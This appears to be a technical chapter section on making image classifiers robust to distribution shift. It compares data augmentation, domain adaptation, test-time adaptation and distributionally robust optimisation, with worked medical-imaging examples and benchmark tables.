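Like AugMix, *RandAugment* (2019) varies position, shape and colour with simple image operations. Earlier systems searched for good combinations of operations by training a small network on part of the data. RandAugment avoids this separate search by leaving only two settings to choose, the number of operations per image and a single strength for all of them. According to *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022), a simple grid search over the two is enough. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) describes experiments in which larger networks and larger training sets needed stronger augmentation, so a strength that works in a small trial may be too weak for the final model.

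DeepAugment mainly varies texture and other local details. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) pass each training image through an image-to-image network, such as one built for image compression, and randomly damage the network, for example by zeroing some of its weights or reversing their sign. The output still shows the same object, but with distortions that would be hard to specify as a list of operations. Stylising training images also varies their texture, because a style-transfer network repaints each photograph in the style of an artwork.

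Mixup combines two training examples instead of altering one. It draws a random λ between 0 and 1 and blends both the images and their labels:

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

A related method, CutMix, pastes a piece of one image into another. Neither method targets spurious features. If waterbirds mostly appear over water in training, a blend that is 70% waterbird will usually have a background that is 70% water, so the correlation remains.

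### Results on natural shifts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* tests augmentation on unmodified images. It introduces ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, and three other datasets. It reports the following error rates, in per cent, on ImageNet-R and on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. All rows except the last use a ResNet-50.

| Training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 63.9 |
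| Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | 25.1 | 68.6 |
| Pre-training on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| Stylised images | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Ordinary, larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 |

Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduced error on renditions by 10.7 points and left error on photographs almost unchanged, so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Adversarial training has the smallest gap between the two error rates, but only because it did so much worse on photographs. Its relative robustness is −4.7 points. Adversarial examples can still help when used differently. With the same type of network, AdvProp gained about as much on ImageNet-R as DeepAugment alone.

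The second dataset, StreetView StoreFronts, contains street photographs to be classified by type of business. The training images were taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. Testing on images from an older camera or an earlier year raised an ordinary network's error by at most 1.4 percentage points, leaving little room for improvement. On images from France, the error rose from 27.2% to 56.7%. AugMix reduced it to 55.4%, but stylised images raised it to 59.3% and DeepAugment to 59.1%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shops differ in architecture and design, and that current augmentations may not be diverse enough to capture these differences.

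Results on the other two datasets were mixed. On DeepFashion Remixed, which varies the size, viewpoint, zoom and visibility of clothes, augmentation raised scores by one or two points, but scores on unshifted images rose by about as much. On Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, every method that had helped on ImageNet-C helped again, and DeepAugment with AugMix had the lowest error. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps with changes in texture and local image statistics, and that no method they tried helps with every shift.

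### Targeted augmentation

If no general method covers new domains, a developer can design an augmentation for the domain in question. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) propose randomising only those features that vary between domains and have no bearing on the label. They leave unchanged any varying features that help to predict it.

Gao and colleagues' main example is iWildCam, where the task is to name the species in each wildlife photograph. The exact arrangement of trees in front of a camera is irrelevant to the species, but the habitat is informative because a wild African elephant won't appear in a Guatemalan forest. If the animal is blurred, the habitat may be the best available clue. They therefore cut out each animal and pasted it only onto backgrounds from other cameras that had recorded the same species. For Camelyon17,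 a set of tissue images in which the task is to find tumours, they randomly varied the colour of the stain, which differs between hospitals because they prepare and scan slides differently.

They also give a theoretical reason why general augmentation may not be enough. In a linear model, let the training data come from D cameras, and let p be the number of features that vary between cameras. C is the extra error on new cameras from ignoring all p features. Even with unlimited images from every training camera, the expected extra error compared with the best possible model is

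- at least C · (1 − D/p) without augmentation, when D is smaller than p
- exactly C if augmentation randomises all p features
- at most an amount that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D with targeted augmentation, once D is large enough

With 100 cameras and the 505 features used in the simulations, the first bound is about 0.8C. It does not depend on the number of photographs, so collecting more from the same cameras would not lower it. When there are few cameras, an irrelevant detail such as the number of trees is enough to identify the camera, which in turn indicates which species to expect. General augmentations such as flips keep those details and have the same lower bound as no augmentation.

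The table gives results on new cameras and at a new hospital. The wildlife score is macro F1, which combines missed and false identifications and counts every species equally.

| Training | iWildCam, macro F1 | Camelyon17, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 65.2 |
| RandAugment | 33.3 | 75.3 |
| Mixup | 28.9 | 69.4 |
| LISA (selective mixing) | 29.6 | 73.6 |
| Targeted | 36.5 | 90.5 |

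On iWildCam, RandAugment improved results on new cameras about as much as its better performance on familiar cameras predicts, while targeted augmentation also added effective robustness. When Gao and colleagues pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, instead of keeping the habitat the same, the score fell from 36.5 to 34.7. Most of the gain over the baseline of 30.2 therefore came from changing the background, even without matching the habitat. Their comparison did not include adversarial training with a perturbation budget.

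The benefit was smaller for a model with broader pre-training. CLIP, a large model that OpenAI trained on images and text, reached 96.0% on Camelyon17 after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.1% with stain variation. Its score on iWildCam rose from 43.5 to 45.5.

### Selective mixing across domains

LISA, the selective method in the table, needs less knowledge of the task. It uses the mixup formula but restricts which examples can be blended (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*). One version blends examples with the same label from different domains, such as a waterbird over water and a waterbird over land, so the background varies while the label stays "waterbird". The other blends examples with different labels from the same domain, so the label changes while the background stays constant.

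On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 56.2% with unrestricted mixup, 89.2% with LISA and 90.6% with group DRO. Reweighting, which gives more weight to the rare groups, reached 88.0%, so the blending may add little on this dataset. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, LISA outperformed both alternatives, reaching 89.3% compared with 87.2% for group DRO and 83.3% for reweighting.

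Waterbirds suits LISA because its backgrounds are irrelevant by design. On iWildCam, blending a savanna with a forest destroys a useful clue, and LISA scored slightly below training without augmentation. The Camelyon17 result is weak evidence about mixing across hospitals, because Yao and colleagues found that LISA worked best there when it ignored hospital labels and only paired tumour with tumour and healthy tissue with healthy tissue.

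### Do augmentations only resemble the tests?

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still a dominant approach to robustness against image corruptions. The main objection is that its gains may arise because the augmentations resemble the test corruptions. To guard against this, the AugMix experiments excluded blur, noise and every other operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue that this precaution is too weak, because blending an image with shifted copies of itself looks much like motion blur, even though neither shifting nor blending is a blur operation.

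To measure resemblance, they represent each transformation by the average change f it makes to a network's internal features. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

d = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖ f(a) − average of f(c) over versions c of the corruption ‖

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of basic augmentation operations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, they found a rank correlation above 0.6 between a network's error and the minimum distance from its augmented training images to the corruption. They use the minimum because a few similar examples are enough. In one test, a network coped well with a type of noise until that noise had almost disappeared from its training mix.

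They then built a set of ten corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C, such as sparkles and checkerboard patterns, and adjusted them to be about equally hard for a network with default augmentation. From their error rates, the gains over that network in percentage points are as follows:

| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in random patches | 8.8 | 1.1 |
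| Stylised images | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

The objection is nearly decisive against noise patches, but AugMix and DeepAugment keep more than half of their gains. However, the DeepAugment networks came from a different source and had different training settings. The gains also depend heavily on which corruptions are included. Without two of the ten, AugMix's improvement falls to 3.1 points.

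Augmentation also helped on the renditions and blurry photographs in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which are natural images and were not generated with image operations. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains may carry over to real images when the real change looks like the augmentation. This is consistent with the failure in France, since none of the augmentations changes the design of a shop. Such resemblance is a flaw in a benchmark that is supposed to measure robustness to unknown corruptions, but a hospital that knows its stains vary uses augmentation to imitate that variation.

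### Generated training images

Text-to-image models could in principle supply images that simple operations can't, such as French storefronts, but recent results give reason for caution. Most of these models are diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares ResNet-50 networks trained on images from 13 text-to-image models with one trained on ImageNet. On real test images, the ImageNet network reached 73.0% accuracy and the others between 9.9% and 45.5%.

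The networks had learned their training images well. The one trained on images from Qwen scored 97.9% on new Qwen images but 9.9% on real ones. Training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model, gave the best result on real images. Generated classes seem easier to tell apart than real ones, so a network can classify generated images well without learning what it needs to classify photographs. However, these networks were trained without any real photographs, so the result does not show that adding some generated images to a real dataset would do harm.

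*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) examines a more realistic use, fine-tuning an existing model on images chosen for a task. Images generated by Stable Diffusion helped on some tasks, but real images retrieved from LAION-2B, Stable Diffusion's training set, did as well or better on every task. The paper attributes part of the difference to visual artefacts and wrong details in the generated images. A developer who wants images of French storefronts should therefore look for real photographs first.

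Developers can reduce the mismatch between generated and real images. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses ImageNet photographs to learn a new "word" for each class, so that the generator produces images closer to ImageNet's, although it generates images for testing rather than training. Generated images also have an established role in adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that such images substantially improve robust classifiers.

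### When augmentation is preferable to adversarial training

The case for augmentation is strongest when the developer can simulate the expected variation. Stain colour is easy to vary at random, while adversarial training with a small pixel budget would cover only slight changes in it. Architecture is hard to simulate, and the storefront results show that general augmentation is a poor substitute.

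Augmentation also has to preserve the label, which takes more care than it does with a small perturbation budget. In *AugMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues show that changing a bird's colours can make it look like a different species. Strong blurring could erase a small lesion from an X-ray, leaving a healthy-looking image labelled as diseased.

Limited computing power is another reason to prefer augmentation. A ten-step PGD attack requires ten passes through the network before the pass that updates it, so each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. *AugMix* also gives a roughly tenfold increase in training time for adversarial training, though as a general remark rather than a measurement. Counted in passes, AugMix itself needs about three times as much computation as ordinary training because it processes three versions of every image. RandAugment processes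 only one, but a grid search over nine settings requires nine training runs. Adversarial training with a single-step attack needs only two passes per update, so computation is a strong objection to adversarial training only when the attack takes many steps.

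## The case for domain adaptation

Adversarial training and data augmentation require developers to decide in advance which changes to prepare for. With domain adaptation, they can instead rely largely on data from the target. If the Spanish hospital can supply X-rays, even without diagnoses, developers can see how they differ from the American ones and fit the network to that difference, rather than guard against every other change that might have happened. Unlabelled data is also much easier to get than labels. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues point out in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) that hospitals accumulate unlabelled tissue slides in normal operation, whereas labelling them takes painstaking work by pathologists.

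Unlabelled images show how the inputs changed but not what happened to the labels, which weakens this argument. If the new hospital's X-rays look hazier, it might have more patients with fluid in their lungs, or just a different scanner. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) note in *RLSbench* that the problem is underspecified without further assumptions, so no adaptation method works for every shift.

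### A bound on the target error

The main theoretical support is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which dates from 2007 and is best known from their 2010 work. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for tasks with two classes. Without the term for sampling error, it is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ*

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of a model h in the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) depends on the set of models the developer is considering. Any two of those models disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest gap between these two shares for any pair. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any model in the set can achieve.

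To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ*. The model h can be wrong in the target only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in the target at most ½ d(S, T) more often than in the source. In the source, they disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound. With a source error of 5%, a ½ d(S, T) of 10 percentage points and a λ* of 3%, the target error is at most 18%.

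Developers can estimate the first two terms from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Estimating λ* would require target labels, so they have to assume that it is small, meaning that some single model works well on both source and target data. This assumption would fail if the two hospitals used different diagnostic criteria.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. A large set of networks may contain two that agree on every American image and disagree on every Spanish one, which makes ½ d(S, T) equal to 1. This could plausibly happen in practice, since Zech and colleagues' network could tell two hospitals apart more than 99.9% of the time. Adaptation methods therefore change either the weight of each source example or the features that the network computes.

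### Reweighting the source data

Under covariate shift, weighting each source example by w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) makes the weighted loss in the source equal to the ordinary loss in the target:

Eₛ[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ] = Eₜ[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Developers rarely know either density, but they can train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the two datasets are equally large and this classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from the target, the input's weight is c/(1 − c). A probability of 80% gives a weight of 4, and 20% gives a weight of 0.25.

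A few large weights can make the weighted average unreliable. Suppose 990 of 1,000 source examples have a weight of 0.5 and the other 10 have a weight of 50.5. The weighted average is then about as precise as an unweighted average of 39 examples, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) deal with large weights by choosing the most even set of weights that still matches certain statistics of the target. They tested the method on American census data, using boosted decision trees to predict whether people in a different state or year earn more than $50,000. Where the shift had raised the average error by 0.14 to 0.24, further training on reweighted source data improved performance by 13.9%, compared with 12.9% for the same data without weights and 27.4% for labelled target data. Most of the gain from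 source data therefore came from the extra training, not the weights.

Weighting matters more when the model is too simple to fit all the data well. When Amoukou and colleagues used a linear model instead, further training without weights helped little or not at all on harmful shifts, while every weighting method helped substantially. By contrast, Garg and colleagues cite findings that weighting has little or no effect on large neural networks after many passes through the data. A network that fits every training example perfectly does not have to trade off errors on some examples against errors on others.

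### Estimating a change in disease rates

Under label shift, developers need only one weight per class, and they can estimate it from a classifier's predictions. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumonia cases in held-out source data and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients. At a new hospital, it flags 55% of all patients. If each class looks the same at both hospitals, the classifier's two rates still apply, so the new prevalence π satisfies

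0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.55

This gives π = 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. If the source prevalence was 0.1, positive examples get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and negative ones a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

The developer can retrain with these weights or simply correct the network's outputs. For a patient with a predicted probability of 30%, the weighted values are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.39, so the corrected probability is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.39), or 79%. With more than two classes, there is one equation for each predicted class. Garg and colleagues mostly use a version that also pulls the weights towards 1 to keep them stable.

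The classifier has to separate the classes, though it doesn't have to be very accurate. The calculation above divides by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so an error of 2 percentage points in the share of flagged patients changes the estimated prevalence by about 3 points. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the same error would change it by 20 points.

The assumption that each class looks the same at both hospitals matters even more. Suppose the true prevalence at the new hospital is only 30%, but its scanner raises the false positive rate to 40%. The classifier then flags 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 55% of patients, as before, and the developer again concludes that half of them have pneumonia. The developer can't distinguish these two cases from the flagged share alone.

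### Aligning features

If scanners differ, developers can try to make the network compute features that look the same for both hospitals. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this with three components. A feature network turns each image into a list of numbers, a label classifier predicts the disease from them, and a domain classifier tries to tell whether they came from a source or a target image. Each training step works as follows:

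1. Compute the features of a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images.
2. Update the label classifier to reduce its loss on the source images.
3. Update the domain classifier to get better at telling the two batches apart.
4. Update the feature network to reduce the label loss and increase the domain classifier's loss.

The word "adversarial" refers to this contest and not to perturbed inputs, so the method doesn't train the network to withstand attacks.

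DANN tries to reduce the divergence term in the bound directly. If no classifier can tell the two sets of features apart, the divergence between them is small for models that use those features. Correlation alignment (CORAL) has the same aim, but it penalises differences between the means and covariances of the two sets instead of training a classifier to tell them apart. It is simpler, but it can miss differences that these statistics don't capture.

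### When alignment raises the target error

Minimising the source error and the divergence does not control λ*, which alignment can increase. Zhao and colleagues show this with a one-dimensional input x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and have label 1 only if they are above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and have label 1 only if they are below 1½. A model that predicts 1 only between −½ and 1½ makes no errors in either domain.

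Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so they align perfectly. But source inputs have label 1 in the upper half of this range, and target inputs have it in the lower half. Any prediction for a given value is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so the source and target errors add up to 1. A model with no source error is wrong about every target input. The transformation raised λ* from 0 to 1, and this increase can't be detected from unlabelled data.

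Different label proportions aren't the cause in this example, because half the inputs in each domain have label 1, but they create a separate problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that identical feature distributions force the classifier to predict each label equally often in both domains. Suppose 10% of source patients and 50% of target patients have pneumonia. A network that flags 10% in both domains misses pneumonia in at least 40% of all target patients. If it flags more, it makes errors in the source, and the two error rates always add up to at least 40%.

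Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound on this sum, which depends on how far the label proportions differ and how closely the features match. With perfect alignment, the bound is only about 7% in this example, so the direct count is more informative. They also trained DANN on four pairs of digit collections with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then declined gradually, while source accuracy kept increasing. Those curves fit the theory, but they don't prove that the difference in label proportions caused the decline.

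*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that alignment is too strict a requirement when the domains already overlap, and gives examples where ordinary training on the source does better. Several methods try to fix the problems with alignment. Importance-weighted DANN estimates the target's label proportions after each pass through the data and weights the source examples to match. Conditional DANN gives the domain classifier both the features and the network's prediction, so that it compares images the network assigns to the same class.

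### Self-training

Self-training doesn't require the two domains to look alike. The network labels the target images itself and then trains on those "pseudo-labels" alongside the real source labels. Simple versions use only predictions above a confidence threshold. FixMatch takes the pseudo-label from a slightly altered image and trains the network to predict it for a strongly altered copy. Noisy Student fully trains one network, the teacher, then uses its pseudo-labels to train another, and repeats the process.

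Self-training works if the network's confident predictions are mostly right, because training on easy target images can then improve its predictions on harder ones. If the new scanner makes the network confidently wrong, self-training reinforces those errors.

### Adapting during use

Sometimes the target images arrive only once the model is in use, and the developer may no longer have the source data because of privacy rules or its size. Tent is a test-time adaptation method for this situation (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020, *Tent*). It reduces the entropy of the network's predictions, which measures their uncertainty:

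H = − Σ_c p_c log p_c

Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 for a prediction of 50% and 0.33 for one of 90%. Tent processes each batch in three steps:

1. In every batch normalisation layer, replace the source mean and variance with those of the current batch.
2. Make predictions for the batch.
3. Compute the gradient of their average entropy, and update only the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its features. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

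The update affects the next batch, so the network needs to process each image only once. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for step 1 alone, 51.7% for AugMix and 50.2% for a method that trains on adversarially chosen noise. Tent did better than the noise method on every type of corruption except noise. However, Wang and colleagues treated each combination of corruption and severity as a separate target, which suits a method that estimates one set of statistics per batch.

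Results on other shifts varied. A network trained on photographed house numbers had an error of 18.2% on handwritten digits, which Tent reduced to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%, probably because most of the initial predictions were wrong and Tent made the network more confident in them. Tent also did not improve results on ImageNetV2 or on CIFAR-10.1, a similar re-creation of CIFAR-10. Both are natural shifts with no obvious change in image quality to correct.

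### Why test-time adaptation can collapse

A network can reach zero entropy without being accurate, by giving every image the same class with full confidence. Wang and colleagues note that with only one image, the trivial solution is to put all the probability on the class the network already rates most likely. They counter this by using batches, since the same scales and shifts have to work for every image in a batch. A single street scene was enough when the task was to label every pixel, presumably because each pixel counts as a separate prediction.

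Small batches give poor estimates of the mean and variance. Batches from one class are worse, because normalisation removes what the images have in common. Suppose a feature for haze averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in pneumonia patients, and the network flags anyone above the training mean of 1. In a batch of only pneumonia patients, the mean is 2, so about half fall below it and are classified as healthy. Minimising entropy then makes the network more confident in those errors.

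*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) describes several fixes. EATA updates the network only on images with low entropy, because uncertain ones can do harm. SAR looks for settings where the entropy stays low even if the parameters change slightly, which makes a single bad update less damaging. MEMO works with one image at a time by creating several altered copies and minimising the entropy of their average prediction. Other methods maximise

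H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

This is zero if every image gets the same class with full confidence, so collapse no longer gives the best score. With two classes, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the network assigns half the images to each with full confidence. But it also rewards varied predictions when all the images belong to one class.

### Results on real-world shifts

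Sagawa and colleagues added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. The table shows results on new domains for four of them: wildlife photographs (iWildCam, scored by macro F1), satellite images classified by land use (FMoW, accuracy in the worst region), tumour images (Camelyon17, accuracy) and satellite images used to predict wealth (PovertyMap, correlation with measured wealth). Every row except the first uses augmentation. SwAV trains the network on unlabelled images before any labels are used.

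| Training | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 | PovertyMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no augmentation | 30.6 | 33.7 | 70.8 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 | 0.49 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1 | 77.9 | 0.36 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 | 0.33 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 | 0.30 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 0.42 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 | 0.45 |

Neither alignment method beat ordinary training on any of the four datasets. Noisy Student and SwAV helped on FMoW and Camelyon17, but not on the other two. On iWildCam, the unlabelled images came from cameras other than the target ones, so that result is weaker evidence about adaptation to a known target. On text, the methods roughly matched ordinary training, and on molecules they all did worse. Faulty code is unlikely to explain the poor results, since every method except CORAL beat ordinary training on a standard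 shift from photographs to sketches.

SwAV's result on Camelyon17 is impressive, but Gao and colleagues reached 90.5% on the same dataset by varying the stain colour, without using any images from the target hospital. Knowing what changes between hospitals helped about as much as having 600,000 unlabelled images from the target hospital, though the two experiments differ in their details.

RLSbench tests what happens when label proportions change too. Garg and colleagues started with 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and resampled the targets to make some classes more common and others rarer. This produced 560 pairs of source and target. They also tested a correction that works with most adaptation methods. It balances the classes during training, using pseudo-labels for the target, and afterwards adjusts the predictions to the estimated target proportions. These are average accuracies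 on the image datasets, in per cent:

| Training | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Tent | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| DANN | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| Conditional DANN | 71.4 | 72.3 |
| FixMatch | 73.4 | 74.1 |
| Noisy Student | 69.7 | 69.6 |

Under the most severe changes in label proportions, every uncorrected method except Noisy Student typically did worse than ordinary training. This is the most important result, and it is not visible in the averages. The correction often added 2 to 10 points when the proportions changed a lot, and made a difference of less than half a point when they didn't. It also outperformed methods designed for this problem, including importance-weighted DANN. On FMoW, however, the correction lowered DANN's score from 60.1% to 54.5%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training.

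The two benchmarks rank DANN and ordinary training in opposite orders on the same tumour images, Camelyon17. In RLSbench, DANN reached 86.7% and ordinary training 77.0%, while Sagawa and colleagues found 68.4% for DANN and 82.0% for ordinary training. RLSbench includes the training hospitals among its targets and varies the label proportions, and the two teams chose their final models differently. Sagawa and colleagues' scores for both methods also varied by 7 to 9 points between runs. A ranking of methods on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how they would rank at a new hospital.

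Choosing settings is also difficult because developers have no target labels to tune on. Garg and colleagues compared stopping training when the model performed best on source data with stopping when it performed best on target data. Accuracy differed by about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tabular data.

Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used fairly small networks. Many of the WILDS models were already pre-trained on ImageNet or text and still did poorly on new domains. Broader pre-training may leave less for adaptation to correct, as it left less for augmentation to correct when Gao and colleagues used CLIP.

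### Choosing between adaptation and adversarial training

Adaptation is the better choice when developers know where the model will be used, can get data from there, and expect changes too large for a perturbation budget to cover. The clearest case is a change in disease rates. Adversarial training keeps every label fixed, so it can't correct for this change, whereas the label-shift calculation needs only a classifier and some unlabelled patient data. Developers should still label enough target data to check the result. More labels may help more than a better adaptation method. On FMoW, ordinary training with true labels for the "unlabelled" images reached 58.7%, compared with 37.8% for Noisy Student.

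If no target data exists before the model is deployed, the only possible form of domain adaptation is test-time adaptation, and the first patients get predictions from a network that has barely adapted. Adversarial training can be done before deployment even without target data, for example when nobody can photograph a robot's surroundings in advance.

A target that keeps changing is also a problem, because weights estimated in January may be wrong by March. Tent can follow gradual changes, but each update builds on earlier ones, and *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate.

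Adaptation is dangerous when attackers can supply some of the inputs, as they can with a public content filter. At a hospital where 10% of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the earlier classifier flags 270 patients, which correctly implies a prevalence of 10%. If someone adds 200 fake images that the classifier flags, it flags 470 of 1,200 and the estimated prevalence rises to 27%. The correction then raises the predicted risk of every real patient. Tent has a similar weakness, because images in one batch influence the predictions for others. Adversarial training leaves the network fixed during use, so a malicious image can still be misclassified but can't change the predictions for other patients.

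## The case for distributionally robust optimisation

Domain adaptation needs data from the target. Developers who have none may still know which kinds of patient could become more common there, such as infants or people in intensive care, and DRO can use that knowledge. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a network can fail on a rare kind of patient with little effect on its training loss. If infants make up 2% of the training data and the network misdiagnoses half of them, they add one percentage point to its error rate. At a hospital where half the patients are infants, they would add 25. During training, DRO gives more weight to the kinds of patient on which the network does badly.

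### Reweighting the training examples

Give every training example i a weight rᵢ. A weight of 2 describes a target where such examples are twice as common as in the source, and the weights must average 1. DRO by reweighting minimises the highest weighted loss that any permitted set of weights can produce:

min over models of max over r of (1/n) Σ rᵢ ℓᵢ, with (1/n) Σ φ(rᵢ) ≤ δ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i, and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so leaving every weight at 1 uses none of the limit δ. The average of φ(rᵢ) is an f-divergence between the reweighted and the original data (most authors write f instead of φ). *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) uses two common choices of φ: r log r, which gives the KL divergence, and (r − 1)², which gives the Pearson divergence.

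For the Pearson divergence and a small δ, the worst case has a simple form:

worst-case loss = average loss + √δ · standard deviation of the losses

Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4, and δ is 1/3. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.52, so the worst-case loss is 0.8. It comes from weighting the hard example by 2 and each of the others by 2/3.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a special case that caps each weight at 1/α. In the formula, φ is zero up to the cap and infinite beyond it. The highest weighted loss is then the mean loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. In the example, with α = 50%, this is the mean of 1.4 and 0.2, which is again 0.8.

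CVaR can protect groups that nobody has labelled. If the target distribution contains only one group, and that group makes up a share p of the training data, its examples need a weight of 1/p. CVaR caps weights at 1/α, so it allows this whenever p is at least α. With α = 1%, CVaR is an upper limit on the average training loss of every group that makes up at least 1% of the data. But the 1% of examples with the highest loss might be mostly mislabelled images.

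### Reweighting compared with moving examples

Adversarial training is based on a form of DRO that moves examples instead of reweighting them, so the two forms cover different shifts. The NIH pneumonia rate is 1.28% and the Spanish rate is 4.90%. If nothing else differed between the hospitals, weighting NIH pneumonia cases by 3.8 and other NIH patients by 0.96 would reproduce the Spanish distribution, at a Pearson divergence of only 0.10. The transport set of Sinha and colleagues can't include this shift because it doesn't allow labels to change.

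If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter, each example moves a short distance, which a transport set can cover. Reweighting can't describe this shift, because no weighting of the old images produces a new one. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) give this reason for using a transport distance when they expect images unlike those in the training data.

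### Why reweighting single examples often fails

Hu and colleagues prove that DRO with an f-divergence can produce the same classifier as ordinary training. In their simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst case shifts weight from right answers to wrong ones as far as δ allows, so the worst-case error depends only on how many answers were wrong. With the Pearson divergence and δ = 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes a worst-case error of 19.5%, and 20% becomes 32.6%. Unless the worst case reaches 100%, the model with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error.

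Choosing between models by this worst-case error therefore gives the same result as choosing by ordinary error, whether a model's mistakes are spread over all patients or fall entirely on infants.

Networks train on smooth losses instead of plain error, but DRO with the usual classification losses still makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the source, provided the model can represent any function and the developer knows the exact source distribution. The extra weights can make the classifier less sure of a label without changing which label it prefers.

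With limited models and finite data, the two methods can produce different classifiers. For models with a single output, however, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of DRO training is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. With the KL divergence, for example, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where δ determines γ. If γ = 1 and the loss is logistic, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin by which the model is right, the weights are proportional to 1 + e⁻ᵐ. Multiplying 1 + e⁻ᵐ by the slope of the logistic loss gives the slope of the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ.

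The steeper loss makes training sensitive to outliers. Suppose a mislabelled X-ray has a margin of −5. Under the logistic loss, its gradient with respect to the margin is about twice as large as that of an image on the decision boundary. Under the exponential loss, it is 148 times as large. DRO doesn't separate mislabelled X-rays from rare ones, because both have a high loss.

Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight datasets. Without distribution shift, DRO on single examples had a higher error than ordinary training on all eight. Under the worst shift in class proportions within a KL limit, DRO beat ordinary training on only two. They suspect that outliers caused these results, but did not measure the effect of outliers separately.

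Their remedy is to give all examples in a group the same weight, so that the weights can describe a change in the group's frequency but can't single out individual mistakes. Developers choose the groups by class, by subcategory, or by when and where someone collected the data. On a dataset of letters with two classes, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | Ordinary error | Error under the worst class proportions |
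|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.3 | 36.6 |
| DRO on single examples | 15.2 | 34.7 |
| DRO on groups | 19.3 | 22.5 |

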